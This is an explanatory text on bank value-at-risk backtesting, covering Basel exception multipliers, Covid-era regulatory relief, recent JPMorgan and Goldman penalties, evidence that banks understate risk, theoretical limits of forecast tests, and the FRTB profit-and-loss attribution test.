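Later US exception counts are not quite comparable with the early ones, because since 2013 US banks have had to exclude fees and similar income from the P&L they test, which should produce more exceptions. Even so, Goldman Sachs had none for nine full quarters before the end of 2018, according to *Goldman suffers first VAR breach since 2016*, an article in the trade publication Risk.net. If the model were correct, the chance of that would be about 0.3%.

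### March 2020 and the relief on multipliers

When the Covid-19 pandemic reached Western markets in early 2020, volatility rose within weeks above anything in most banks' data windows. Goldman's worst loss that quarter was a record 266% of its VaR, according to Risk.net's *Goldman chalks up highest VAR breach since pandemic*.

This time supervisors stepped in before the multipliers had much effect. On 30 March 2020 the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, let British firms offset any increase in required capital caused by new exceptions. They could do this by making an equal cut in the separate capital they held for risks that their VaR models left out. On 16 April the European Central Bank (ECB) temporarily lowered the additional multiplier that its supervisors had set for each bank based on the quality of its model, to compensate for the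 increase caused by exceptions. Both authorities planned to review the measures after six months.

In June the European Union also changed its law, allowing supervisors to let a bank exclude its 2020 and 2021 exceptions if they did not result from deficiencies in its model. The US capital rule already allowed an agency to notify a bank in writing that a different multiplier was appropriate, so American supervisors could give relief to individual banks without new legislation.

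The British and ECB measures removed only the effect of exceptions on capital. Banks still had to count and report them. The EU law went further, but its condition raises the old question of how to distinguish bad luck from a model that is slow to adapt.

Bank of America's average one-day 99% VaR rose from $34 million in the third quarter of 2019 to $81 million in the second quarter of 2020 and $109 million in the third, as the bank added data from the Covid turmoil to its model, according to *Factoring in Covid turmoil amped Bank of America's VAR in Q3*. If its regulatory VaR rose in proportion, the VaR-based part of its capital requirement more than tripled without any change in the multiplier. Raising the multiplier from 3 to 4 as well would have made that part 4.3 times as large.

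### Exceptions and penalties in 2025 and 2026

Exceptions remained rare for a while after the pandemic. Risk.net counted nine across 34 US banks in the third quarter of one year, whereas correct models would have produced about 21.

JPMorgan Chase then became the clearest recent case of a penalty. It had two exceptions in the last quarter of 2024, with losses of 108% and 262% of VaR, and two more in the first quarter of 2025, at 154% and 115%, according to *JP Morgan’s VAR limits blown twice during haywire Q1*. Two further exceptions followed in the second quarter, after President Trump announced tariffs on 2 April. The sixth took the multiplier to 3.5. The bank's own regulatory disclosures show what happened to its capital:

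| JPMorgan Chase | 30 June 2025 | 30 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Exceptions in the quarter | 2 | 0 |
| Multiplier | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| Average ten-day VaR | $211 million | $209 million |
| Capital for VaR | $740 million | $628 million |
| Average stressed VaR | $441 million | $459 million |
| Capital for stressed VaR | $1,543 million | $1,377 million |

US banks also calculate a stressed VaR from a twelve-month period of market stress, and the same multiplier applies to it. VaR barely changed between the two dates, so nearly all of the $112 million fall in capital for VaR came from a lower multiplier.

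Raising JPMorgan Chase's multiplier from 3 to 3.5 added $326 million to its capital requirement (half of $211 million plus half of $441 million), according to figures in the bank's disclosure for the second quarter of 2025. The penalty raised its total requirement for market risk by about 4%, and the bank had $303 billion of its main class of capital. The rules define risk-weighted assets as the capital figure times 12.5, which gives the $4.1 billion in the headline of *Double VAR breach in Q2 adds $4.1bn to JP Morgan’s market RWAs*. *JP Morgan slapped with capital penalty after banks lose $631m*, an article in the magazine Global Trading, describes the penalty as "billions more in market risk capital", but the billions are risk-weighted assets.

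Bankers told Global Trading that exceptions were a fact of life in such volatile markets. That fairly describes April 2025, but four of JPMorgan's six exceptions came before the tariff announcement. The bank's disclosure explains more generally that the number of exceptions can differ from expectations when current volatility is materially different from volatility in the twelve months of data behind its VaR. This is true, and it means the model adapts slowly to changes in volatility.

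In the same quarter, Goldman lost $153 million and $142 million on its two exception days but earned an average of $119 million a day from trading. Much of that revenue comes from clients' new business, which the backtest leaves out, so a bank can have a poor backtest even in a record quarter.

JPMorgan Chase's multiplier was back at 3.0 by June 2026, but by then exceptions had accumulated at other banks. Goldman had one in the last quarter of 2025 (*Goldman tripped up by VAR in Q4*) and three in the first quarter of 2026. This lifted its multiplier above 3 for the first time in more than a decade, according to Risk.net's *Wall Street giants rack up VAR breaches*, which also reports that JPMorgan and Bank of America had two exceptions each in the first quarter. Another volatile period followed in the third quarter of 2026, when exceptions at US banks more than doubled and both Bank of America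 and Goldman received higher multipliers (Buttle 2026, *Bank of America, Goldman hit with higher VAR capital multipliers*).

One or two penalties are weak evidence of a problem with the models. If 34 banks all had correct models, three or four would still be outside the green zone at any one time by chance. The timing of the exceptions is stronger evidence, because these banks' exceptions repeatedly occur together in volatile quarters.

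### Should supervisors suspend the penalty in a crisis?

Exceptions come in crises, so the penalties raise banks' capital requirements when new capital is hard to find. A bank can meet the higher requirement by cutting its trading positions instead, but if many banks sell at once, prices fall further and cause more losses. O'Brien and Berkowitz argue more generally in *Estimating Bank Trading Risk* that institutions that limit themselves by VaR will buy together when volatility is low and sell together when it is high. Economists call a rule procyclical if it amplifies swings in markets or the economy. The ECB cited banks' ability to keep making markets as a reason for its relief in 2020.

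The evidence that VaR has this effect is mixed. O'Brien and Szerszen found that the five banks' VaRs rose together in the crisis, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.82. But the rise took months, and they doubt that such a slow adjustment could produce the strong feedback the theory predicts. A better model might be more procyclical, because a GARCH forecast that more than doubles within weeks raises the capital requirement quickly even if the multiplier stays the same. Suspending the penalty therefore removes only part of the problem.

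A stronger argument for relief is that the additions to the multiplier are meant to make up for a VaR that is too low. Once a bank has added data from the turmoil to its model, as Bank of America did in 2020, the VaR may no longer be too low, but the exceptions stay in the count for about a year. The same fault then raises the bank's capital requirement twice, through a higher VaR and a higher multiplier.

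The record of 2007 and 2008 supports the opposite view. VaR took many months to catch up, and the highest multiplier raises capital by only a third. To reach the loss exceeded on 1% of days, bank 3 would have needed a VaR 28% higher, roughly the increase that the table of additions provides. Bank 1 would have needed 62% more, bank 5 90% more, bank 4 more than three times its VaR, and bank 2 twelve times. The full penalty would have been too small for four of the five banks, and suspending it would have increased their shortfall.

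General relief also helps the banks with the worst models most. In the same crisis, one bank had exceptions on 2.7% of days and another on 10%, and a supervisor who waives the additions for both removes the incentive to be more like the first. Banks that expect a waiver in every crisis have less reason to invest in a model that responds quickly, since such a model is most useful in a crisis. The penalty hardly ever applies in calm years, so if supervisors also suspended it in crises, it would seldom apply at all.

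The size of the penalty matters too. An extra $326 million was no threat to JPMorgan in 2025 and is very unlikely to have forced the bank to sell anything. The same addition is harder to absorb when VaR has tripled and the bank has less capital to spare.

These arguments support making relief depend on what each bank has done to update its model. A supervisor could keep counting exceptions, apply the addition while VaR still lags behind the market, and remove it early once the bank has updated its model and the new forecasts prove accurate. Under the 1996 allowance for regime shifts, banks were already expected to update their models quickly. But a few weeks of new forecasts provide little evidence of accuracy, so the supervisor would have to judge the update mainly by examining the model.

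## Can a bank pass the test with a bad model?

A bank that reports too low a VaR can expect to hold less capital than an honest bank, even with the penalties for its extra exceptions. Under the 1996 multipliers and with normally distributed P&L, its expected capital is about 4% lower if its "99%" VaR covers only 98% or 97% of days, and 8.5% lower if it covers 95%. A bank can also report a correct VaR and concentrate its risk in losses larger than that VaR. In theory, a forecaster who knows nothing about markets can pass almost any test that an honest expert is sure to pass.

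### What a low VaR saves

A bank's long-run average capital is its average multiplier times its reported ten-day VaR. Take the bank whose correct one-day VaR is $2.0 million, and suppose that it reports a figure with only 98% coverage. The probabilities of five to nine exceptions, and of ten or more, in the Basel Committee's error table give an average multiplier of

A bank can pass the test with a bad model. Suppose a 99% value-at-risk model really covers only 98% of daily outcomes, so that losses exceed the estimate twice as often as they should. If exceptions are independent, the bank has about a 43.9% chance of recording four or fewer in 250 trading days, which keeps it in the green zone with a capital multiplier of 3. The multiplier rises by 0.40 at five exceptions and by up to 1.00 at ten or more. Weighting each increase by its probability gives an expected multiplier of 3 + 0.40 ×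 17.7% + 0.50 × 14.8% + 0.65 × 10.5% + 0.75 × 6.5% + 0.85 × 3.6% + 1.00 × 3.0% ≈ 3.32.

Under the normal distribution, the reported VaR is $2.0 million × 2.05/2.33, or about $1.77 million. Multiplying by √10 and then by 3.32 gives about $18.6 million of capital. An honest bank has an average multiplier of 3.05 and needs $19.3 million. The same steps give the other rows of this table, whose last column replaces the normal distribution with the fat-tailed one from Campbell's example (Student's t with five degrees of freedom):

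| True coverage of the reported VaR | Reported one-day VaR | Average multiplier | Average capital | Saving | Saving with fat tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% (honest) | $2.00 million | 3.05 | $19.3 million | – | – |
| 98% | $1.77 million | 3.32 | $18.6 million | 3.8% | 11% |
| 97% | $1.62 million | 3.63 | $18.6 million | 3.7% | 14% |
| 95% | $1.41 million | 3.94 | $17.6 million | 8.5% | 23% |
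| 90% | $1.10 million | 4.00 | $13.9 million | 28% | 42% |

The saving jumps in the last row because the multiplier is capped at 4, so a bank already certain to be in the red zone can lower its VaR further without raising its multiplier. A bank that reports any VaR below about 76% of the correct figure needs less capital than if it reported the correct one, even if it always has the maximum multiplier.

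These are long-run averages, and the saving is larger at the start. A bank with an honest record that switches to a 97% VaR cuts its capital requirement by 19% at once, while the exceptions that will raise its multiplier take months to accumulate. A bank that is short of capital now but expects to have more next year may find the switch attractive.

Losing approval for the model is a stronger deterrent, but mainly against large understatements of risk. Suppose a supervisor withdraws approval for a year whenever the count reaches ten, and the standardised approach then requires 50% more capital than an accurate model (an invented figure). The 95% bank would lose an average of $8.9 million of capital relief a year to save $1.6 million. The 98% bank reaches ten exceptions in only 3% of years, so withdrawals would cost it about $0.2 million a year on average, and it would still save about $0.5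 million.

### Are the penalties too low?

Lucas (2001), in *Evaluating the Basle Guidelines for Backtesting Banks' Internal Risk Management Models*, modelled a bank's choice of VaR under simplified Basel rules. In the model, the bank tends to under-report its risk, and Lucas concluded that only a much stricter penalty scheme would align its incentives with the supervisor's. An earlier version, *Testing backtesting* (Lucas 1998), reached the same result for banks with different planning horizons and for fat-tailed portfolios. da Veiga, Chan and McAleer (2009), in *It Pays to Violate*, compared five common volatility models and found that the lowest capital charges came from models with too many exceptions.

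In the example above, making the scheme's additions one and a half times as large would remove the saving at 98%, 97% and 95% coverage if P&L is normal. With the fat-tailed distribution, they would have to be about two and a half times as large. This supports Lucas, although the conclusion depends a good deal on the tails of the distribution.

Cuoco and Liu, in *An analysis of VaR-based capital requirements*, are more favourable to the Basel mechanism. They let the bank choose both its investments and its reported VaR over time, and find that the mechanism can be very effective if the threat of higher future requirements is strong enough. Whether it is strong enough is disputed. The reward for understating risk, four per cent of market risk capital, is small given that it invites a supervisor's questions, and most banks have in fact overstated their risk in calm years. The arithmetic makes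 understatement more plausible for banks to which capital is unusually valuable.

The current rules leave this incentive almost unchanged. Sizova (2021) argues in *Banks' Next Top Model* that they weaken it because they halve the additions to the multiplier. But they also halve the basic multiplier, from 3 to 1.5, so an exception raises capital by about the same percentage as before.

### A correct VaR with a large loss behind it

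A bank can exploit the test without misreporting anything. The earlier portfolio of $60 million in shares and $40 million in bonds had a VaR of $2.0 million, based on 200 days of past prices. Suppose the bank also sells a contract under which it must pay $10 million on any day when shares fall by more than 5%. Shares fell that far on only one of the 200 days, so the contract loses money on 0.5% of days. The worst simulated loss rises to $13.4 million, but the VaR stays at $2.0 million.

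The exception count doesn't rise either, because a day on which shares fall by more than 5% was already an exception. The bank's capital requirement may even fall. If the buyer pays $60,000 a day and the model includes this income, each of the other simulated losses shrinks by $60,000. VaR then drops to $1.94 million, and required capital under the 1996 formula drops by about $0.6 million.

A trading desk that held only such contracts would make a small profit on 99.5% of days. Its 99% VaR would be zero, and each payout would be an exception. The desk would average 1.25 exceptions a year, half the number that a correct 99% VaR usually produces. It would have a 99% chance of staying in the green zone and a 29% chance of having no exceptions all year.

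The backtest result is correct here, since losses exceed VaR on no more than 1% of days. The problem is using VaR to measure risk. Expected shortfall (ES) reflects the contract's risk better, rising from $2.2 million to about $4.2 million at the 97.5% level when the contract is added to the portfolio. But ES also depends on the data. If the contract paid out only when shares fell by more than 7%, none of the 200 days would trigger it, and a historical simulation would show no increase in VaR or ES.

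### Banks that are short of equity

Begley and colleagues looked for evidence that banks understate VaR when they most want to save capital. Their 2017 study covers 16 large commercial banks in the United States, Canada and Europe from 2002 to 2013, with 497 quarterly observations from the banks' financial reports. They tested whether a bank's ratio of equity to assets at the start of a quarter was related to its exceptions during that quarter.

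If a bank reports honestly, its VaR moves with its risk, so exceptions occur on 1% of days whether the bank takes more or less risk when it gets into difficulty. Equity should therefore not predict exceptions. To test this, Begley and colleagues compared each bank with its own average, which removes lasting differences in modelling skill, and with other banks in the same quarter, which removes shocks that hit the whole market.

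When a bank's equity fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more exceptions in the following quarter, against an average of 0.54. Under some simplifying assumptions, Begley and colleagues estimate that this corresponds to a VaR about 20% too low. In 2008, the VaR-based requirement averaged 4.1% of these banks' main class of capital and reached 13.3% at one of them, so a 20% understatement would have reduced the requirement by roughly 1% to 3% of that capital.

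Low equity and exceptions may also have a common cause that doesn't involve deliberate understatement. A bank whose model adjusts slowly goes into a crisis unprepared, loses money, and keeps having exceptions while the model catches up. To separate the two explanations, the researchers compared banks on either side of the amber zone boundary. A bank with at most three exceptions in the past three quarters can expect to stay green, and has a strong reason to avoid more. A bank with four to eight can expect to be in the amber zone anyway, so it has less to lose from understating its risk. Model quality should not change abruptly between three exceptions and four.

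Banks in the higher group averaged 2.38 exceptions in the next quarter, compared with 0.28 in the lower group. Low equity also had a larger effect on banks in the higher group. But that group contains only 24 observations, which makes it hard to distinguish a jump at the boundary from a steep rise across it. A model that adjusts slowly would also produce more exceptions after a bad spell than after a quiet one. However, when Begley and colleagues moved the boundary to other points, they found no meaningful effect.

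The results hold after excluding 2007 or controlling for a bank's earlier exceptions. But after excluding the whole crisis, from the third quarter of 2007 to the end of 2009, the effect of equity is no longer distinguishable from zero in the version with full controls. Nearly all the evidence therefore comes from a period when, as O'Brien and Szerszen found, banks' VaRs took many months to adjust to market conditions. The study shows that deliberate understatement was likely during the crisis, though it doesn't quite rule out slow models as the explanation. It provides little evidence of deliberate understatement at other times.

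### How a bank could lower its VaR

Begley and colleagues found one sign of how banks might do it. Reported VaR normally rises after volatile markets, but it rose less at banks with low equity. In *Strategic Risk-Modelling by Banks*, Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova studied the modelling choices of 17 banks, using their reports from 2002 to 2019. Banks reported about 10% more risk when they used Monte Carlo simulation, about 13% more when they scaled up a one-day VaR instead of calculating the ten-day figure directly, and about 50% more when they used more than the minimum one year of data.

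None of these choices had an economically significant effect on the chance of a penalty. Banks with low equity were also about 30% less likely to make the cautious choice. Since all the options are legal and defensible, a supervisor would have trouble proving a bank's motive for choosing one. There is some reason to doubt the 50% figure, because only one bank in the sample ever changed how much data it used, so the estimate compares different banks, which may have held different portfolios. The version accepted for publication, *Strategic Risk Modelling by Banks* (Merrouche, Mariathasan and Sizova, 2026), adds that banks with the softer simulation method had higher actual market risk but reported less of it.

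The backtest seems to put only light pressure on banks to improve their models. Sizova counted 98 model revisions at 19 banks between 2002 and 2016; 53 lowered capital requirements and 30 raised them. Each additional exception in the past year made a bank about 3 percentage points more likely to move to a stricter model. Sizova also reports that American banks had about two and a half times as many exceptions, relative to other banks, after new rules took effect in 2013. American banks also had to stop counting fees in the tested P&L that year, which makes the increase weaker evidence of hidden risk.

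### JPMorgan's new model in 2012

In late January 2012, JPMorgan Chase changed the VaR model for its Chief Investment Office, the unit behind the "London Whale" credit derivatives trades. The bank initially reported an average VaR of $67 million for the unit in the first quarter. Once the size of the losses became clear, it went back to the old method and restated the figure as $129 million, according to GlobalCapital's *Trust is the first casualty of VaR*. The trades lost about $6.2 billion in total.

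Backtesting provided little evidence when JPMorgan approved the new model, because a new model has no record of live forecasts. A bank can test the model on old positions and prices instead, but JPMorgan's own investigation, published in January 2013, found that the reviewers had done only limited backtesting because the unit lacked the older position data. It also found that a spreadsheet divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which probably halved the volatility estimate. The bank discovered this error only after it had decided to stop relying on the model.

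A daily exception count for the unit alone could have exposed the error fairly quickly. If the old VaR figure was right and P&L was roughly normal, losses would exceed a halved 99% VaR on about 12% of days, or eight or nine times in the 70 or so trading days before the restatement. But the multiplier depends on a count for the whole bank, where gains in other units can offset one unit's losses. An exception count also would not have shown the size of the eventual loss, which built up over months in positions that were too large to sell.

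### Passing without knowing anything

A good record is usually taken as a sign that the forecaster knows something. The simplest counterexample is a rule that looks only at its own exceptions:

tomorrow's VaR = today's VaR + s × hit,

where the hit is 0.99 after an exception and −0.01 otherwise, and s is a fixed step. With s at $0.5 million, VaR rises by $495,000 after each exception and falls by $5,000 on every other day. Adding up the changes over T days with N exceptions gives

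N/T = 1% + (final VaR − first VaR)/(s × T).

If losses and gains are limited in size, VaR can't keep drifting in one direction. Once it is above the largest possible loss, there are no exceptions and it must fall. The last term therefore shrinks towards zero as T grows, and the exception rate approaches 1% whatever the market does. In a single year, this rule produces five exceptions only if VaR ends the year $1.25 million higher than it started. The rule uses no information about the bank's positions, and a test based on the timing of exceptions would often detect it.

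In a more demanding test, the forecaster gives a probability every day, say of a loss above $2 million. The tester checks whether such losses occurred on about 10% of the days when the forecaster said 10%, then does the same for every other forecast. Forecasts that pass are called calibrated. In 1998 Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a forecaster who knows only the past outcomes can pass this test in the long run, with a probability as close to one as desired, on any sequence of outcomes.

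The forecaster has to randomise, because an adversary who could predict the forecasts could produce a large loss whenever the forecast was below 50% and prevent one whenever it was 50% or more. The forecasts would then be badly wrong on both kinds of day. If the forecaster chooses at random between, say, 49% and 51%, the adversary can't predict whether the forecast will be above or below 50%. A method that works against this worst case also works against markets, which are not adversaries of this kind.

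Alvaro Sandroni showed in 2003 that the problem extends beyond calibration. His result covers any test that ends after a fixed number of days, uses only the daily forecasts and outcomes, and gives a forecaster who reports the true probabilities at least a 95% chance of passing, whatever those probabilities are. For any such test, some random method of forecasting has at least a 95% chance of passing on every possible sequence of outcomes, without any knowledge of the true probabilities.

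The proof treats the test as a game in which the forecaster tries to pass and nature tries to make the forecaster fail. If the forecaster knew how nature would choose the outcomes, reporting the true probabilities would pass 95% of the time. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the forecaster can do as well without knowing nature's strategy, by randomising the forecasts suitably. This loophole exists because the test guarantees that true forecasts will pass 95% of the time, whatever the true probabilities are.

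E-backtesting also limits the chance of rejecting a correct model, through Ville's inequality, and a bank can pass it without any statistical skill by reporting a very large VaR and ES. The capital rule makes this unattractive, since the bank would have to hold capital against those figures. Sandroni's theorem concerns only whether a forecaster can pass, and it doesn't imply that an ignorant one can pass without holding a lot of capital. It is harder for a bank to keep its average VaR low as well as have few exceptions.

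There are ways to escape the theorem, each at a price:

- The tester can assume something about the world, for example that volatility follows one of a limited set of patterns. An ignorant forecaster may then fail, but so may a correct one if the assumption is wrong.
- The tester can demand the whole theory on the first day, including what it would predict after events that never happen. Eddie Dekel and Yossi Feinberg showed in 2006 that some tests of this kind can't be passed on every sequence without knowledge. They may take arbitrarily long to reject a bad theory, however.
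- The tester can bring in a second forecaster.

### Larger losses and better rivals

Hidden tail positions are the easiest of these problems to address, because a test can take account of the size of losses. Kerkhof and Melenberg (2002), in *Backtesting for Risk-Based Regulatory Capital*, found in simulations that tests of ES outperformed tests of VaR in samples of realistic size, provided that the ES was at a suitably less extreme level. Suppose the bank's model had left out the $10 million contract, so that it reported an ES of $2.2 million. One payout would add 10/(2.2 × 6.25), or about 0.73, to Acerbi and Székely's statistic over 250 days, raising it from its expected value of 1 to just above the cutoff of 1.7. But 29% of years would have no payout and so no evidence, and in the other years the evidence would arrive only with the loss itself.

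Comparing the bank with a rival forecaster helps with the theoretical problem. Suppose the rival knows the true probabilities. Each day, the supervisor divides the probability that the bank gave to what happened by the probability that the rival gave to it, and multiplies the daily ratios together. The product is an e-process with an expected value of at most one, so it has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, even if the bank randomises its forecasts. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein published a comparative test based on this principle in 2008.

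Supervisors could compare a bank's forecasts with those of a fairly good model, such as a GARCH model fitted to the bank's own P&L. This benchmark would be imperfect, but an ignorant forecaster would still struggle to match it. Begley and colleagues suggest comparing banks with one another. If most banks have one exception in a quarter and one bank has six, bad luck in the markets explains less of the difference. However, such comparisons only identify the better forecaster, and all the forecasters may be missing the same risk. Mariathasan and colleagues note that banks' models have been growing more alike, which makes this problem more likely and harder to detect.

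### Charging the bank for its own forecast

The Federal Reserve's pre-commitment proposal gives up testing the model and relies on a penalty for losses above the capital that the bank chose to hold. In a simple version, the bank commits capital K at a cost of c per dollar and pays a fine of f for each dollar by which its loss L exceeds K. Its expected cost is

c × K + f × E[(L − K)+].

One more dollar of capital costs c and saves f whenever the loss exceeds K, so the bank does best where

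P(L > K) = c/f.

If capital costs an extra cent per dollar each quarter and the fine is one dollar for each dollar of loss above K, the bank chooses the K that it expects its losses to exceed in 1% of quarters. It has no reason to misstate this figure, because the charges give it the same incentive as the scoring rule for VaR, with money in place of points. The supervisor gets the bank's estimate of the 99th percentile without seeing the model, and a bank with a poor model pays for idle capital or fines.

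The argument fails when the bank can't pay the fine. Suppose a hidden position has a 0.5% chance each quarter of a loss that ruins the bank. The bank ignores the fine for that loss, since it couldn't pay it, and commits only enough capital to keep its other losses from exceeding the commitment in more than 1% of quarters. The true chance of exceeding the commitment is then 1.5%, and the fine does nothing to discourage the position that could ruin the bank. Kupiec and O'Brien (1997), in *The Pre-Commitment Approach*, studied the scheme together with fixed-rate deposit insurance, which makes the problem worse because a bank pays the same premium however much risk it passes to the insurer.

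Supervisors never adopted pre-commitment. The alternative is to inspect the model itself, as Colliard proposes in *Strategic Selection of Risk Models and Bank Capital Regulation*. In that analysis, audits discourage banks from choosing a convenient model but are expensive. The supervisor therefore makes capital requirements less sensitive to the model's output than would otherwise be ideal, which reduces both the bank's gain from distorting the model and the number of audits needed.

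## Why is counting exceptions no longer enough to keep an internal model?

A low exception count doesn't show whether a model includes the right risks. The Basel Committee's 2019 market risk standard, known as the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book (FRTB), therefore also requires each trading desk to pass a profit and loss attribution (PLA) test before it can use the bank's internal model. This test compares the daily P&L from the desk's risk model with the hypothetical P&L from the bank's front-office pricing systems, which value positions for the traders and the accounts. A desk that fails must use the standardised approach, which usually requires more capital. Some large banks have chosen the standardised approach from the start.

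### Approval desk by desk

A trading desk is a group of traders who follow one strategy under common risk limits. In a bank-wide count, one desk's gains can hide another's losses. Judging each desk separately addresses this weakness and lets a supervisor withdraw the model from a single desk.

Under the Basel Committee's *MAR30 Internal models approach*, a bank nominates the desks it wants to model and tests them every quarter. It may not exclude a desk on the grounds that the standardised approach would give that desk a lower capital requirement, and it must wait at least a year before nominating a desk it has excluded. If the desks that pass account for less than 10% of the bank's market risk capital, the bank can no longer use internal models for any desk.

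### Why capital uses ES and the backtest uses VaR

The Committee based capital on expected shortfall (ES) because VaR ignores the size of the losses beyond it. For normally distributed P&L, the change makes almost no difference, since a 97.5% ES is 2.34 standard deviations and a 99% VaR is 2.33. With the fat-tailed distribution in Campbell's example, ES is about 5% higher. The difference is largest for hidden tail positions such as the $10 million crash contract described earlier.

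No single day's result can confirm or refute the expected shortfall (ES) used for capital, because it describes a period of market stress and horizons of 10 to 120 days. A bank could instead backtest a one-day ES calculated from current data, but that test needs more information than an exception count. The Basel Committee kept the count and applied it to each desk at two levels, 97.5% and 99%. The losses that enter ES begin at the 97.5% level. A bank can still pass both counts with an ES that is much too low.

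### Twelve exceptions at 99%, or thirty at 97.5%

A trading desk can no longer use its internal model if it has more than 12 exceptions to its 99% VaR in twelve months, or more than 30 to its 97.5% VaR. The bank counts exceptions as it does for the bank-wide test.

These limits are very lenient. By the binomial formula, a correct model has a chance of about two in a million of producing 13 or more exceptions in 250 days. The other rows of this table come from the Basel Committee's error table:

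| True coverage of the "99%" VaR | Expected exceptions a year | Chance that the desk keeps its model | Chance of staying green in the bank-wide test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% (correct) | 2.5 | 99.9998% | 89.2% |
| 98% | 5 | 99.8% | 43.9% |
| 97% | 7.5 | 96.0% | 12.8% |
| 96% | 10 | 79.5% | 2.7% |
| 95% | 12.5 | 51.8% | 0.5% |

A model with five times as many exceptions as it should therefore passes about half the time. The limit of 30 exceptions at the 97.5% level adds little. A correct model produces about six and has less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of exceeding 30. The model in the last row produces only about 21 if P&L is normal and VaR is too low by the same proportion at both levels.

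One argument for such loose limits is that a large bank has many desks. If 50 desks all had correct models and were held to the bank-wide boundary of five exceptions, about five desks would fail each check on average. Another argument is that losing the model is a much heavier penalty than a higher multiplier, which the bank still faces if its overall count is high. But with limits this loose, finding moderately bad desk models falls mostly to the PLA test.

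The Basel Committee also restricts how a desk calculates the VaR for its backtest. The desk must weight each of the past twelve months equally, and the bank may not rescale the data at its own discretion in a way that shortens this window. This removes one way to manipulate VaR but also rules out some of the quick adjustment that helped GARCH models outperform banks' own models in 2008.

### Two P&L figures for the same day

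Once the front office has calculated the day's hypothetical P&L, the bank revalues the same positions with the desk's risk model, using only the model's own pricing formulas and risk factors. The Basel Committee calls the result the risk-theoretical P&L. The bank calculates it from that day's actual market movements, so it isn't a forecast. If the model includes every important risk factor and prices positions well, the two figures should be close.

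After 250 days the bank compares the two series in two ways. For the Spearman correlation, it ranks the days in each series from the lowest P&L to the highest and calculates the correlation between the ranks:

r = covariance of the two sets of ranks / (product of their standard deviations).

The result is 1 if both series put the days in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic ignores the order of the days. For any P&L level x, let F(x) be the share of days on which hypothetical P&L was at or below x, and G(x) the same share for the risk model. Then

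KS = the largest value of |F(x) − G(x)| over all x.

Suppose the front office recorded losses of at least $100,000 on 60 of the 250 days, and the risk model showed losses that large on only 28. The gap between the two frequencies at that level is 32/250, or 0.128.

| PLA zone | Spearman correlation | KS statistic | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Above 0.80, and | below 0.09 | The desk uses the model |
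| Amber | Any result that is neither green nor red | | The desk uses the model, and the bank pays a surcharge |
| Red | Below 0.70, or | above 0.12 | The desk moves to the standardised approach |

The rank correlation and the KS statistic each detect errors that the other misses. A model that always shows half the true P&L has a perfect rank correlation, but its KS statistic would be about 0.16 if P&L is normally distributed. A model that shows gains and losses of the right size on the wrong days passes the KS test but has a low correlation.

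The Committee gives a p-value of 0.055 for a KS statistic of 0.12. That would be the false-alarm rate for independent samples from the same distribution, but the two series describe the same positions on the same days, so a good model should fail less often.

The surcharge for amber desks cancels part of what the bank saves by using models. Under the Basel formula, it is half the saving multiplied by the amber desks' share of the modelled desks' standardised capital. If models save a bank $40 million and amber desks account for a quarter of that capital, the surcharge is $5 million. The original 2016 standard had no amber zone. The Committee proposed one after banks argued that the test was too hard to pass, according to Risk.net's *Basel to scrap automatic fails for P&L test*. Banks that simulated the new thresholds found the zone too narrow to prevent sudden jumps in capital, Risk.net reported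 in *Amber zone in new P&L test ‘almost useless’, say banks*.

### Evidence from ordinary days

A backtest checks whether the bank correctly forecast the size of rare losses, so only two or three days in a year are relevant. The PLA test uses all 250 days because it checks whether the model explains gains and losses that have already happened. A year of data is enough to measure a correlation of about 0.75 to within roughly 0.06 either way, so one year can reveal a missing risk factor even if the desk has never had a large loss.

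Comparing the risk model's daily profit and loss with the front office's can reveal some tail risks early. Suppose a desk sells a one-year contract that pays out only if shares crash. The contract's market value changes on ordinary days as a crash seems more or less likely, and the front office records those changes. A risk model that omits the contract won't reproduce them. An exception count might not reveal the omission until the crash.

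The PLA test does not check whether the bank expects market movements of the right size. If a bank halved every volatility estimate in its model, its VaR would be far too low but its PLA results would not change, because both P&L series use the day's actual market movements. A desk therefore has to pass backtesting as well as the PLA test.

### A well-hedged desk that fails

Suppose a desk owns bonds issued by a development bank. Changes in interest rates typically move their value by $1.0 million a day (one standard deviation), and news about the issuer moves it by another $0.1 million. The risk department has no price history for these bonds, so its model uses the prices of a similar issuer's bonds. Those also move by about $0.1 million a day for reasons specific to that issuer, but on different days.

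The desk then sells government bond futures, which gain when the bonds fall, and so removes 95% of its interest-rate risk. Here are five invented days, in thousands of dollars:

| Day | Bonds only: risk model | Bonds only: front office | Hedged: risk model | Hedged: front office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1,080 | +880 | +130 | −70 |
| 2 | −650 | −650 | −80 | −80 |
| 3 | +180 | +350 | −10 | +160 |
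| 4 | −1,520 | −1,320 | −190 | +10 |
| 5 | +950 | +780 | +190 | +20 |
| Rank correlation | 1.0 | | 0.3 | |

The hedge doesn't change the model's error on any day, so the error on day 1 is $200,000 with or without it. Without the hedge, that error is small compared with the effect of interest rates, and the two series rank the days identically. The hedge removes most of the interest-rate risk, which leaves the error dominant. Over a long record with normally distributed movements, the correlation would be about 0.99 for the bonds alone and 0.19 for the hedged desk, which would be well inside the red zone.

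The hedge cut the desk's true 99% VaR by nearly 90%, from about $2.3 million to $0.26 million. The model's VaR is also $0.26 million, because the similar bonds are as volatile as the real ones. The desk still loses approval to use its internal model, even though its VaR is correct.

The model does have a fault, although the result looks perverse. Suppose the desk replaced the futures with a short position in the similar issuer's bonds, which profits when they fall. Because the model uses one price series for both bonds, it would show no gains or losses and a VaR of zero, when the true VaR would be about $0.33 million. The earlier figure was correct only because the desk held just one of the two bonds. A supervisor who approves a model for whatever the desk may hold next month has good reason to care about this, but a test that ignores how few dollars are at stake seems a crude way to act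 on it.

Small differences between computer systems cause a related problem. The Basel Committee lets a bank align the data behind the two figures if the data come from different providers or times of day, but doesn't let it adjust for "residual operational noise", such as minor mismatches from moving positions between systems. On a hedged desk with very little P&L, this noise can be a noticeable part of the total.

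### Risk factors with too few prices

The bonds in the example are also hard to model because they rarely trade. If a bond's price changes in the database only once a month, most of its daily returns are zero. The bank could use the price history of a similar bond instead, but that bond may behave differently in a crisis.

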